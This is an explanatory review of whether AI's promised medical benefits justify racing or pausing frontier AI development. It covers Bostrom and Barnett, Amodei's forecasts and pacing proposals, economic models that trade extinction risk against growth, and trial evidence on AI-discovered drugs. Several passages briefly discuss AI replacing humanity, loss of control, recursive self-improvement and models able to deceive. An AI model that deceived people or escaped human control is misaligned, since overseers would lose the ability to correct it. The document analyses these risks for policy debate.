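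Part of her reason is that she doesn't expect AI to cure cancer soon. Chess programs can generate unlimited data by playing themselves, but cancer data come from slow biological experiments and clinical trials, and nobody may experiment freely on patients. She says she would cheer for more powerful AI if its only result were a cure for cancer, but its effects are much broader and society isn't ready for them. According to AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026), a summary of the essay, she would wait longer for medical gains if that gave society more time to deal with problems such as unemployment, surveillance and warfare.

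In the discussion of *the costs of caution*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a man who had thought about the question while his wife was dying also favored caution, even though people like her would not benefit. These two cases don't show what most patients want, and waiting is a smaller sacrifice for Pierson, whose expectations are low, than it would be for someone who believed a cure was near. But they show that life expectancy alone doesn't determine what a person wants, as Bostrom acknowledges when he mentions old people who might accept a delay for a grandchild's sake.

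Pierson also thinks researchers have yet to make full use of existing AI, which is relevant to the complaint that Bostrom neglects other routes to a longer life. Bostrom did model a case in which the death rate falls to the level of healthy young adults just before launch. The best pause gets longer, but not dramatically, partly because he assumes safety research progresses fastest early on. With a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%, the best pause becomes much longer when the initial risk is high. Bostrom thinks such a sudden fall in the death rate is unlikely because new medicines need long trials and more time to reach patients. This is reasonable, but trials would also delay medicines designed by superintelligence, whereas his models lower the death rate immediately at launch.

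### Whether preventing a benefit is a harm

Barnett calls the deaths during a pause a harm, while Bostrom calls them a cost. The LessWrong critic who objected to Barnett's word accepts that a patient who dies of cancer is harmed, but by the disease rather than the regulator. The critic holds that people have no right to the results of scientists' work, except where public money has already paid for it.

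Force alone can't explain what turns a lost benefit into a harm, although the comparison with a gunman who stops a surgeon suggests that it does. As the critic pointed out, a surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation harms the patient without forcing anyone to do anything. A more plausible explanation is that the patient already had a claim to the surgeon's help.

If so, a law that took away the sepsis and breast screening tools that Newton describes would harm the patients who rely on them. Most transformative benefits, however, would come from models nobody has built yet. A law that delayed those models would take nothing away from patients, though people could still die because of the delay.

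If a company releases a dangerous system and it kills people, the company has harmed them in the ordinary sense and without their agreement. Anyone who thinks that causing deaths is worse than failing to prevent them should therefore demand more justification from the developer than from a regulator who imposes a pause. Someone who cares only about outcomes can ignore this distinction, but then calling a pause a harm adds nothing to the argument beyond the number of deaths.

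### If AI replaced humanity

In his forum essay *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, Barnett argues that Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" doesn't apply to AI. AI systems that killed everyone could still carry on civilization and spread across the galaxies, so he calls such an event a catastrophe of replacement. It would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive today, but the vast future Bostrom wanted to protect could still happen.

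This addresses only half of Bostrom's definition, which also includes outcomes that permanently and drastically limit the potential of life from Earth. A civilization of machines with no conscious experience would probably qualify. Barnett thinks this worry is confused, because he sees no reason why only biological brains could have moral value. He may be right, but on the impersonal view a small chance that he is wrong is enough to justify a pause. If there were a 1% chance that the AI civilization would be worthless, a ten-year pause would need to lower the risk of takeover by only one part in a million to be worthwhile.

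Barnett's second reply is that a delay matters in the long run only if it permanently changes the future instead of postponing an inevitable transition to AI control. He thinks nobody can predict whether it will, since experts can't even agree on what a housing policy will do in thirty years. In a separate LessWrong exchange about how far ahead governments plan, one of Bostrom's critics argued that people can predict the distant effects of extinction, because a country whose citizens are all dead no longer exists. That is true of human extinction, but it's much harder to predict whether a pause would improve the values of whatever AI eventually takes control.

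Barnett's doubts about prediction also create a problem for his own argument. He counts much longer lives as a benefit of faster AI, and Bostrom's models give each person about 1,400 years of life. Anyone who ignores future generations because nobody can predict that far ahead should also ignore most of those centuries. Otherwise the calculation includes the long-run benefits of AI but not its long-run costs. Someone could consistently count the centuries and ignore future generations by holding that only existing people matter, but that is a moral claim, and the difficulty of prediction doesn't support it.

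Barnett would accept a one-year delay in exchange for a ten-percentage-point cut in extinction risk. He observes that most scenarios in which AI kills everyone assume extremely capable AI, which could equally be used to cure aging. That is a good reason to take both possibilities seriously, but it doesn't make them equally likely, and nobody would benefit from a cure if AI caused extinction.

He expects little from a pause mainly because airplanes, cars, elevators and anesthesia became safer when people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. This is good evidence that testing AI only in laboratories will miss many ordinary faults. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because engineers could study a plane crash and improve the next plane, but nobody would be left to fix anything after an extinction.

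## AI executives' forecasts of faster science and their use in policy debates

Bostrom and Barnett both assume that sufficiently capable AI would soon prevent a great many deaths. The best-known arguments for this come from people who run AI companies, and the most detailed is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei still repeats the forecast but now wants the industry to slow down.

### The "compressed 21st century"

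Amodei's forecast covers the first five to ten years after the arrival of what he calls powerful AI. He means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and can direct laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owner could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed.

Amodei estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene editor CRISPR. He thinks these discoveries are limited mainly by a lack of insight, because a small number of scientists make them, often the same people repeatedly, and some come much later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realize that it could serve as a general gene editor. Because most such discoveries don't depend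 on one another, many AI researchers could pursue them at the same time. Amodei concludes that AI could make them at least ten times as frequent and fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

The evidence about who makes discoveries is weaker than it looks. The same few scientists may keep succeeding because they have the best laboratories, and missed connections look easy to spot in hindsight. Discoveries also need a lot of further work. Amodei notes that researchers have had to keep improving CRISPR's accuracy to make it safe for patients.

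The effect of faster discoveries on overall progress depends on whether AI speeds up the later work too. Suppose that major discoveries account for half of progress and AI speeds up only those, by a factor of ten. If the two halves add up independently, biology moves 5.5 times as fast, and 100 years of progress take 18 years. If every treatment needs a discovery and then an equally long stretch of slower work, biology moves less than twice as fast. Amodei responds that AI would do nearly everything biologists do, including designing experiments and running them through robots or human assistants.

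He doesn't expect this to remove every limit. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, many experiments have to be done in sequence, and some fields lack data that no amount of intelligence can replace. He is therefore very skeptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in a single year. McCarty, a science writer who responded to the essay in *Levers for Biological Progress*, gave such bottlenecks more weight and thought that biologists would have to solve them first. Pierson also doubts that cancer will be cured quickly, because experiments and trials are slow.

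Amodei thinks that clinical trials take so long mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Drugs that work very well get through faster. His example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months. The vaccines were an unusually favorable case because many trial participants catch the disease within months during a pandemic, whereas researchers testing a drug to prevent Alzheimer's have to wait years for healthy people to fall ill.

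His list of likely results, which he says he drew up without a rigorous method, includes preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious disease, preventing Alzheimer's, curing most mental illness and extending the human lifespan to about 150 years. He thinks cancer deaths and new cases could each fall by 95% or more, and notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace, they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a 95% cut would take nearly 150 years. So even compressing a full century of progress would not achieve the cut in deaths he thinks possible unless AI also exceeded the historical trend.

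Amodei's lifespan forecast similarly extrapolates from past gains. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, but mostly because fewer children died, as he acknowledges. Slowing aging is a different problem, and he thinks it may depend on finding reliable biological markers of aging, since researchers can't wait for trial participants to reach 150.

### The dates

In October 2024 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. On an aggressive timeline, he expected everything on his list within 7 to 12 years, or between 2031 and 2036. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) saw a decent chance that powerful AI was one to two years away and a very strong chance that it would come in the next few. That September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to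 ten years, which again means between 2031 and 2036.

The earliest date for powerful AI became about a year later, but the date for the cures did not change. In the 2024 forecast, the five to ten years began when powerful AI arrived. By September 2026, they had apparently already begun. If powerful AI arrives in 2027 or 2028, the original forecast puts the cures between 2032 and 2038. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty, but the short version omits the condition that powerful AI must arrive first, on which the whole forecast depends.

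Other executives have made similar forecasts in less detail. Hassabis told the CBS program *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might help to end all disease, perhaps within the next decade or so. Altman said in January 2025 that people would see diseases cured at an unprecedented rate. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, and his wife Priscilla Chan set a much later date when they pledged $3 billion in 2016 toward curing, preventing or managing all diseases by the end of the century. Nobody can test Altman's forecast because it has no date or number, and the deadline for Zuckerberg's is decades away.

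### What the forecasts support

Executives have used these forecasts to argue for different policies. Altman made his at the White House, where President Trump was announcing Stargate, a huge data-center construction program. Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, responded to the September essay by backing independent auditors, but he added that companies also need to speed up AI's benefits and spread them widely. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, he concluded that closed and open models must both be able to thrive, and that a handful of entities must not control the technology. This position would suit Microsoft, which sells access to many developers' models, though it may also be right.

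Amodei made the most specific proposal in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He expects AI to produce many more drug candidates and warns that they will jam an approval system that typically takes seven to eight years per drug. He therefore asks American and European regulators to prepare standards for new kinds of evidence. These include computer predictions of toxicity that could replace some animal tests, and surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that stand in for slow outcomes such as survival.

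Regulators would lose little by preparing such standards even if the forecast is wrong, because they would apply them only once the methods worked. Amodei also wants more radical shortcuts to approval and warns agencies against excessive skepticism. Following this advice would be riskier, because patients would suffer if regulators relaxed their scrutiny in expectation of better drugs and the drugs turned out no better than today's.

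In the same essay he asks for stricter rules on AI itself. Independent testers would examine the most powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other dangers, and the government could block a release. He defends the contrast by saying that he worries more about slow regulators than about missed dangers when it comes to drugs and other products of AI. His figures support this, since a reform that cut two years from drug approval would bring new medicines forward by about as much as a two-year slowdown in AI would delay them.

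Opponents of a slowdown also cite medical progress. A column in The Blaze credits the models that followed GPT-2, an early language model, with expanding what AI could do in medicine and mathematics. It notes that OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, and that the model didn't destroy civilization. But OpenAI's stated concerns were fake news, impersonation and spam, and the survival of civilization doesn't test those. The column is right that warnings need evidence, but claims about medical benefits need it too, and greater capability in medicine doesn't show that AI has cured patients.

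### The case for pacing

Amodei's forecast of the benefits barely changed during 2026, but the policies he supported changed considerably. In January he favored limited rules until the evidence of danger grew stronger, arguing that regulation can destroy economic value and often backfires. He also called a substantial slowdown untenable because authoritarian countries would continue developing AI. By June he wanted mandatory testing, and by September he wanted companies to slow the improvement of their models.

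He gave two reasons for the last change. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He feared that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which he regarded as a warning to the whole industry, partly because similar but less severe incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

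He also thinks extra time has become more useful. He saw little point in the pause others proposed in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to prevent later dangers, he thought, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show what can go wrong, and he believes "an extra year or two" of research on them could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

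Amodei proposes starting with outside evaluators who work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development, and governments would try to bring in authoritarian states. In November Amodei argued that people can change the chance of an AI disaster by training models carefully and holding them back when something looks wrong, so he rejects comparing AI to a throw of dice with fixed odds.

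He has personal reasons to care about the speed of medical progress. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. His forecast can be used to estimate roughly how long a slowdown in AI would delay a cure. If a cure would take 50 years of ordinary research or five years with powerful AI, and a slowdown postpones powerful AI by two years while ordinary research continues, 48 years of ordinary research remain when powerful AI arrives. AI completes that work in 4.8 years, so the cure comes 1.8 years later than it would have without the slowdown.

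The loss looks larger on any particular date. Five years from the start, patients would have 32 years' worth of medical progress instead of 50. This is the best argument his opponents can draw from his forecast. Still, even by Barnett's comparison, a two-year slowdown would be worthwhile if it reduced extinction risk by about 1.7 percentage points.

The measures Amodei proposes would probably delay AI's benefits much less. In November he suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland (2026) estimated the rule's effect in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the rule began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and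 the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. He describes these as the medians of wide distributions.

The automation of white-collar work is probably the closer match to Amodei's powerful AI, so a fair guess is that the cures would be delayed by about four months. About 0.25% of people die in that time. Even if AI would have saved all of them, the waiting period would need to lower the risk by at most a quarter of a percentage point to make up for their deaths.

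Lifland objects that such a short delay would also add little safety. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate one. Amodei rejects a pause because of AI's benefits, the danger that authoritarian states would develop powerful AI first, and his belief that companies can build AI safely. The last reason matters most in this dispute, because people would get the benefits only if the launch went well.

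### Scoring the forecasts

None of the deadlines in Amodei's medical forecasts has passed yet. The Townhall columnist who asked after two years which diseases AI had cured was asking too early, because even the optimistic version of the forecasts allowed seven years. Some of the forecasts are specific enough to check later, and the table lists what an observer could look for.

| Forecast in the 2024 essay | What an observer could check |
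|---|---|
| Major biological discoveries at ten times the present rate | About ten a year instead of one, if judges agree beforehand on what counts as major |
| Cancer deaths and new cases down by 95% or more | Death records and cancer registries |
| Lifespan of 150 | Nobody can reach that age in time, but death rates among old people would have to fall steeply |
| About half of AI's health benefits reaching the poorest countries within five to ten years | No agreed measure of the total exists |

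The discovery rate is the most useful of these, because a tenfold rise would show up within a year or two of powerful AI arriving, long before anyone could count cures. The September version of the forecast is much harder to score. It has a date, but scoring it would require a list of "major diseases". Amodei also wrote only that AI "could" cure most of them, where a careful forecaster would have given a probability, so a failure would not strictly prove him wrong.

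Amodei and his rivals also gain when people believe their forecasts. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that Anthropic has confidentially filed a draft prospectus with American securities regulators, the first formal step toward selling shares to the public. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company boasts of a potential market of $30 trillion. Investors who expect AI to cure most diseases will find that figure easier to accept.

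Warnings can help a company too, because they imply that its product is powerful. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, says the September essay could be read as a marketing ploy ahead of the share sale, though he chooses to take Amodei at his word. These interests do not make the forecasts false, but they are a good reason to judge them by their arguments and give little weight to the forecasters' confidence. Amodei acknowledged in 2024 that AI companies can come across as propagandists when they dwell on the benefits.

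The executives' defenders can fairly answer that nobody knows the technology better. Amodei sees models before the public does, and he has worked as a biologist. In about four years, AI has gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. His expertise is a good reason to take seriously his view of what AI will soon be able to do. It is less useful for predicting how long patients will take to respond to a drug or how quickly regulators will change their rules, and the dates for the cures depend on both.

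His warnings about the risks make him more believable than someone who only promotes AI, but they don't independently confirm his forecast of cures, because he derives both from the assumption that powerful AI will arrive soon. If it arrives late, the cures and much of the danger will too. Anyone who cites his timetable for curing disease to argue against a slowdown, while dismissing his timetable for catastrophe, needs a separate reason to think such powerful systems would be safe.

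## Economic models that trade catastrophe against growth and longer lives

Bostrom and Barnett measure the years of life that would be lost to a slowdown. AI's promoters also promise wealth, and Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has modeled how much extinction risk that wealth would justify. In his models it usually justifies very little, unless AI also lengthens people's lives.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

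In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines a planner who acts for everyone and decides how many years, T, to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption (what people spend on goods and services) at a rate g and carries a chance δ of killing everyone. Consumption per person grows from c0 to c0 × e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that survivors keep their new level of consumption forever.

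Write v for the value of a year of life, as a multiple of a year's consumption. Running the AI for another year gains g and loses δ × v, so the planner stops when

v = g/δ

In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v, the ratio of the two, is about 6. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, the planner runs it until v reaches 10, the ratio of growth to risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, the planner never starts, because v is already above the new limit of 5.

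As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to live for and an extra dollar matters less to them. How fast it rises depends on the utility function, which converts consumption into well-being:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

Here γ sets the curvature, or how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar halves if γ is 1 and falls to a quarter if γ is 2. Being dead counts as zero, and the constant ū makes being alive better than that. When γ is 1, the second term becomes log c.

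Today's consumption is set at 1. With γ = 1, v equals 6 + log c and reaches 10 when consumption has grown 55-fold. With γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1 and reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 57%. The table shows what the planner does in each case when the yearly risk is 1%.

| γ | Years of running AI | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
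| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

With γ = 2, well-being is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. Well-being is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so unlimited wealth would raise it by only a sixth, while extinction would reduce it to zero. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar result with a different model. Their planner accepts large risks only if well-being has no upper limit, and even then would pay a great deal to reduce them.

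Jones infers that poor people would accept bigger gambles than rich people, because extra money benefits them more. That is plausible, but his formula breaks down at low incomes. With γ = 2, v falls to zero at a consumption of about $5,700 a year, a seventh of the American average, which would imply that billions of people are no better off alive than dead.

### Why longer life changes the answer

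Jones's second model offers a single choice, which is to launch an AI that may kill everyone immediately or never to launch it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, an extreme case known as a singularity. AI may also halve the death rate, which in this model doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. These are the largest risks of extinction worth accepting:

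| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Singularity | Singularity and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, infinite wealth justifies only slightly more risk than 10% growth does, but longer life raises the acceptable risk many times over. Jones argues that this is because longer life is "in the same units" as extinction risk. Extra consumption soon stops adding much to well-being, while an extra year of life adds a full year of well-being, just as extinction takes full years away. With the 1% discount rate Jones uses, halving the death rate makes a survivor's future worth a third more. A 25% chance of losing that future cancels the gain, and the extra consumption accounts for the rest of the acceptable risk.

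Halving death rates at every age would add only about eight years to an adult's life, not double it, because death rates roughly double with every eight years of adult age. For someone with 40 years left, that gain justifies a risk of about 13% at the same discount rate. Cut-offs of 25% or more require medicine that slows aging itself, which Bostrom also assumes.

Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk of catastrophe. If AI doesn't lengthen life, the acceptable risk falls toward zero as the discount rate approaches zero, because an endless future is at stake. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, partly because Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so the population grows faster forever. With a fixed number of births each year, doubling the length of life justifies a risk of at most 50%. Both figures are compatible with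 Bostrom's older case for delay, because Jones compares launching AI with never launching it, and a delayed AI could still lengthen lives.

Jones notes that it may be best to wait until the risk is lower. Houlden (2024), in a forum post also called *The AI Dilemma*, added the option to wait, along with 2% yearly growth when the AI is off. In the most affected case, this growth alone cut the best running time from 37 years to 15. Houlden also modeled a six-month pause that lowered the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raised welfare, by up to 3.27%, only when γ was low and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell to 0.9%. A planner with a low γ runs the AI for a long time, so a small cut in the yearly risk adds up.

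Another doubt is whether the ceiling on well-being is fixed. A rich person today can buy medicines that no king could buy a thousand years ago, so new products may raise the ceiling. If AI invents many such products, a model with γ = 2 understates what people would gain. Trammell's *Utility Growth and the VSL* offers a way to check this against history without assuming any shape for the utility function. It estimates how fast well-being has grown from the value of a year of life, which shows how much well-being is worth in dollars, and interest rates, which show how fast an extra dollar loses its value to people. However, the method covers only levels of wealth that people have already reached, and Jones's question is about much higher ones.

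### When only humanity's survival counts

In Jones's model, leaving the AI off carries no risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that if any dangerous technology already exists, stagnation is also risky. Growth can lower the total risk by bringing protective technology sooner, or by making people rich enough to spend more on safety. They conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may be high.

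Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom cites, includes the background risk of catastrophe during a delay and maximizes only the chance that humanity survives and gets a safe superintelligence. If the risk from launching AI falls by 10% a year and the background risk is 0.1% a year, waiting is worthwhile until the launch risk is about 1%.

Bostrom's formula has almost the same form, with each person's yearly chance of dying in place of the background risk, but it puts the acceptable risk at about 6% even at the actual death rate. The results differ because Bostrom's model counts the benefits missed by everyone who dies during the wait as a loss, while the survival model gives those deaths no weight as long as humanity survives.

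In the survival model, a safety discovery could also backfire. Suppose a government thinks it has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war. If it cares only about its own survival, it would launch AI once the risk of catastrophe fell to about 9%. A published technique that cut the risk from 12% to 8% would therefore lead it to launch at once, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1%.

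### What a month of delay is worth

Both models place the danger at launch. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, instead spreads it over the 18 months in which AI might go from automating software engineering to surpassing top experts at almost everything. The danger, an irreversible loss of human control, comes partly from running the current model and partly from each step to a stronger one. Gan takes the starting figures from the AI Futures Project, which estimates a 75% chance of catastrophe if development runs at full speed.

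He adds up the danger of each month into a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75% probability corresponds to H = 1.386. If the company pauses development for a month and then resumes the same path, the month is worth

m × A − w

where m is the proportion of later danger that a month of safety research removes, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the danger of running the present model for another month. At the start this comes to 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by almost three percentage points.

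A month's pause is worth more early on because the current model is still fairly harmless and nearly all the danger lies ahead. Three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. Pausing then prevents less and means living longer with a dangerous model. The value of a month's pause turns negative after 15.9 months, or after 16.7 if the company moves its research computers to safety work during the pause. If safety research achieves nothing, every month of delay adds danger.

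Gan's results give only modest support to Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause later. A later pause can be better if stronger models make safety research more productive and early findings become less useful. When Gan assumes that productivity triples and half the knowledge fades, the best time to start a year-long pause moves from the beginning to month 9.2. The risk is then 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

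Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured m. He chose its value so that a year's pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, matching another judgment by the AI Futures Project. At that value, safety research removes about 64% of the later danger in a year, compared with 10% in the survival model's example.

Early delay can still be worthwhile under much weaker assumptions. Suppose the risk at full speed is 10%, which is at the upper end of the median answers in surveys of AI researchers, and that loss of control would kill everyone. With Gan's value of m, the first month of delay cuts the risk by about 0.8 percentage points, while about 0.06% of people die in a month. Even if AI would have saved all of them, that month of delay would save as many lives in expectation as it lost if safety research were only about a tenth as productive as Gan assumes.

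Gan also estimates what customers lose. He considers a regulator who caps the danger in any month at about 5% and allows development to be delayed by at most a year. One way to meet both limits is to spend the first year entirely on safety research and then develop at the original pace, with most of the computing power still going to safety. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including all the value from the first two years. The risk falls to 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as he assumes. If it is less than 57% as productive, no policy can meet both limits. Gan measures lost services and lost lives in separate units, so the regulator still has to judge whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

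### How much to spend on safety

In the later paper *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. He notes that American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. He compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

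His baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years and that spending could remove up to half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable risk. The optimal policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, even if future generations are given no weight. Across ten million simulations with different inputs, optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP, though in a third of them it is zero.

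The baseline calculation is inconsistent, at least in the draft of March 2025. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs each person about 1.6 years' income, but it cuts the risk by only a third of a percentage point, which is worth about 0.4 years' income at the model's value of life. Jones appears to value lives in years of income but count only one of the ten years of spending. With the full cost included, the baseline justifies no spending, a 5% risk justifies about 8% of GDP a year, and a 10% risk justifies 15.8%. Heavy spending is therefore still justified if the surveyed researchers are right about the danger, but not at the 1% risk Jones presents as cautious.

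### Which inputs rest on data

| Input | Value in the models | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a year of life | 6 times yearly consumption | Estimates that American agencies use |
| Curvature γ | 1 to 3 | Economists mostly favor values above 1 |
| Present death rate | 1% a year in Jones's model | Close to the actual 0.76% |
| Death rate with AI | Half the present rate | Hypothetical |
| Growth with AI | 10% a year | Hypothetical |
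| Risk from AI | 1% or 2% a year for Jones, 75% in all for Gan | Invented for Jones, forecasters' judgment for Gan |
| Effect of delay on risk | 10% a year in the survival model, 8.3% a month for Gan | Illustration, and a fit to forecasters' judgment |

Jones calls the yearly risks he uses "completely made up". The value of life is the best-supported input, but it measures how people trade money against small risks. Nobody has observed how they would trade money against a one-in-four chance of extinction.

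Jones has since become more cautious about growth. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Christopher Tonetti expect AI to make output about 4% higher by 2040, according to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economy would gain that much in about six months. With γ = 2, a permanent 4% rise in consumption justifies an extinction risk of only about 0.3%, even if the whole rise comes at once. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) attributes the delay to bottlenecks, since AI can't speed up growth much until it has automated nearly all the steps that now depend on people. The danger could come sooner, because an attacker with a powerful AI has to break only one link, such as the financial system.

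## What clinical trials show about drugs found with AI

Jones blames bottlenecks for AI's slow effect on growth, and some of the slowest are in medicine, where a new drug has to pass years of tests before doctors can prescribe it. Companies have been running these tests on drugs they found with AI since about 2015. The results are the most direct evidence on p, the chance that the promised benefits arrive on time.

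### The path from target to approval

Drug research usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) that scientists believe drives a disease. In the preclinical stage, researchers look for a compound that acts on the target, improve it, and test it in cells and animals. Phase 1 trials give the drug to a small group of people, mainly to check its safety and how the body absorbs and clears it. Phase 2 is the first real test of whether it helps patients. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group, and the company then submits the results to a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

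The whole path takes 10 to 15 years, according to the review *From Lab to Clinic*. The table's success rates for each clinical step come from *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), which covers 10,954 programs from 2014 to 2023, each testing one drug against one disease. Chancellor works for Citeline, which sells data on drug development. The average durations come from the 2021 edition of the same series, and the preclinical range comes from another review, *AI in Drug Discovery*.

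| Step | Usual time | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target, finding a compound, preclinical tests | 3 to 6 years | No comparable figure |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 47.3% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 28.0% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 55.0% |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91.8% |

Multiplying the four rates gives 6.7%, so about one drug in fifteen that enters phase 1 reaches the market. An analysis published in 2014 found a rate of 10.4%. Chancellor suggests that companies may have developed the easy drugs first. They also now test more cancer drugs, of which only 4.7% succeed.

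AI has shortened the preclinical stage for some drugs. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* reports that Insilico Medicine, a drug discovery software company, took about 18 months to go from choosing a target to a finished compound for its lung drug rentosertib, compared with a typical four to five years. Lantern Pharma, a cancer drug company, told The Pharmaceutical Journal that it had brought three drugs to trials in about three years each, instead of the usual four to seven. These are the companies' best cases, and it isn't possible to know how long the same projects would have taken without AI, but a saving of one to three years is plausible.

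Clinical development took 10 years on average in 2025, up from 8.9 the year before, according to *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article in Applied Clinical Trials by Brian O'Dwyer, an executive at IQVIA, which runs trials for drug makers. The article also reports that recruiting patients took 16.3 months, up from 14.9. The gaps between one trial and the next grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Even if AI eliminated the preclinical stage, a typical drug would still need about ten years of clinical development.

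### What counts as an AI-discovered drug

A Goldman Sachs report, summarized in the newsletter column *Must AI cure cancer?*, distinguishes three ways AI can contribute to a drug. It can match an existing drug to a new disease (repurposing), design a molecule that acts on a target biologists already understand, or identify a target that few people had studied. Researchers can also combine these, as Insilico did when its software proposed both the target and the molecule for rentosertib.

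The number of AI-discovered drugs depends on which of these a researcher includes. The best-known count is in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* by Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), who reviewed the pipelines of more than 100 biotechnology companies founded around AI. They included all three kinds, as well as vaccines and antibodies, and found 75 that had entered trials since 2015. Of these, 67 were still in trials in 2023, about 1% of all drugs in clinical development. IntuitionLabs, which sells AI services to drug makers, puts the number at 24 under a narrower definition.

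Even the narrow label can overstate AI's role. *Predictive, Not Prescriptive* criticizes the publicity around one drug that AI had supposedly discovered "end-to-end". Human experts had chosen the target, chemists had made and tested the molecule in the ordinary way, and researchers had used animal studies to set the dose. The count also misses some AI use, because large drug companies use AI too and their drugs end up in the comparison group. As the tools spread, it will become harder to find drugs developed without AI to compare with.

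A better molecule for a known target can produce a safer or more convenient treatment, but diseases that have no good treatment often lack a proven target. A forecast that AI will cure most of those diseases therefore depends on AI choosing targets well. In the programs that IQVIA examined, most companies had used AI to design molecules, usually for known targets, and a smaller share had used it to find the target.

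### Success rates across many drugs

Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80–90% of AI-discovered drugs succeeded in phase 1, well above the historical range of 40–65%, and that about 40% succeeded in phase 2, which they considered normal. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, a review of kidney disease research, gives the underlying counts as 21 of 24 drugs in phase 1 and 4 of 10 in phase 2.

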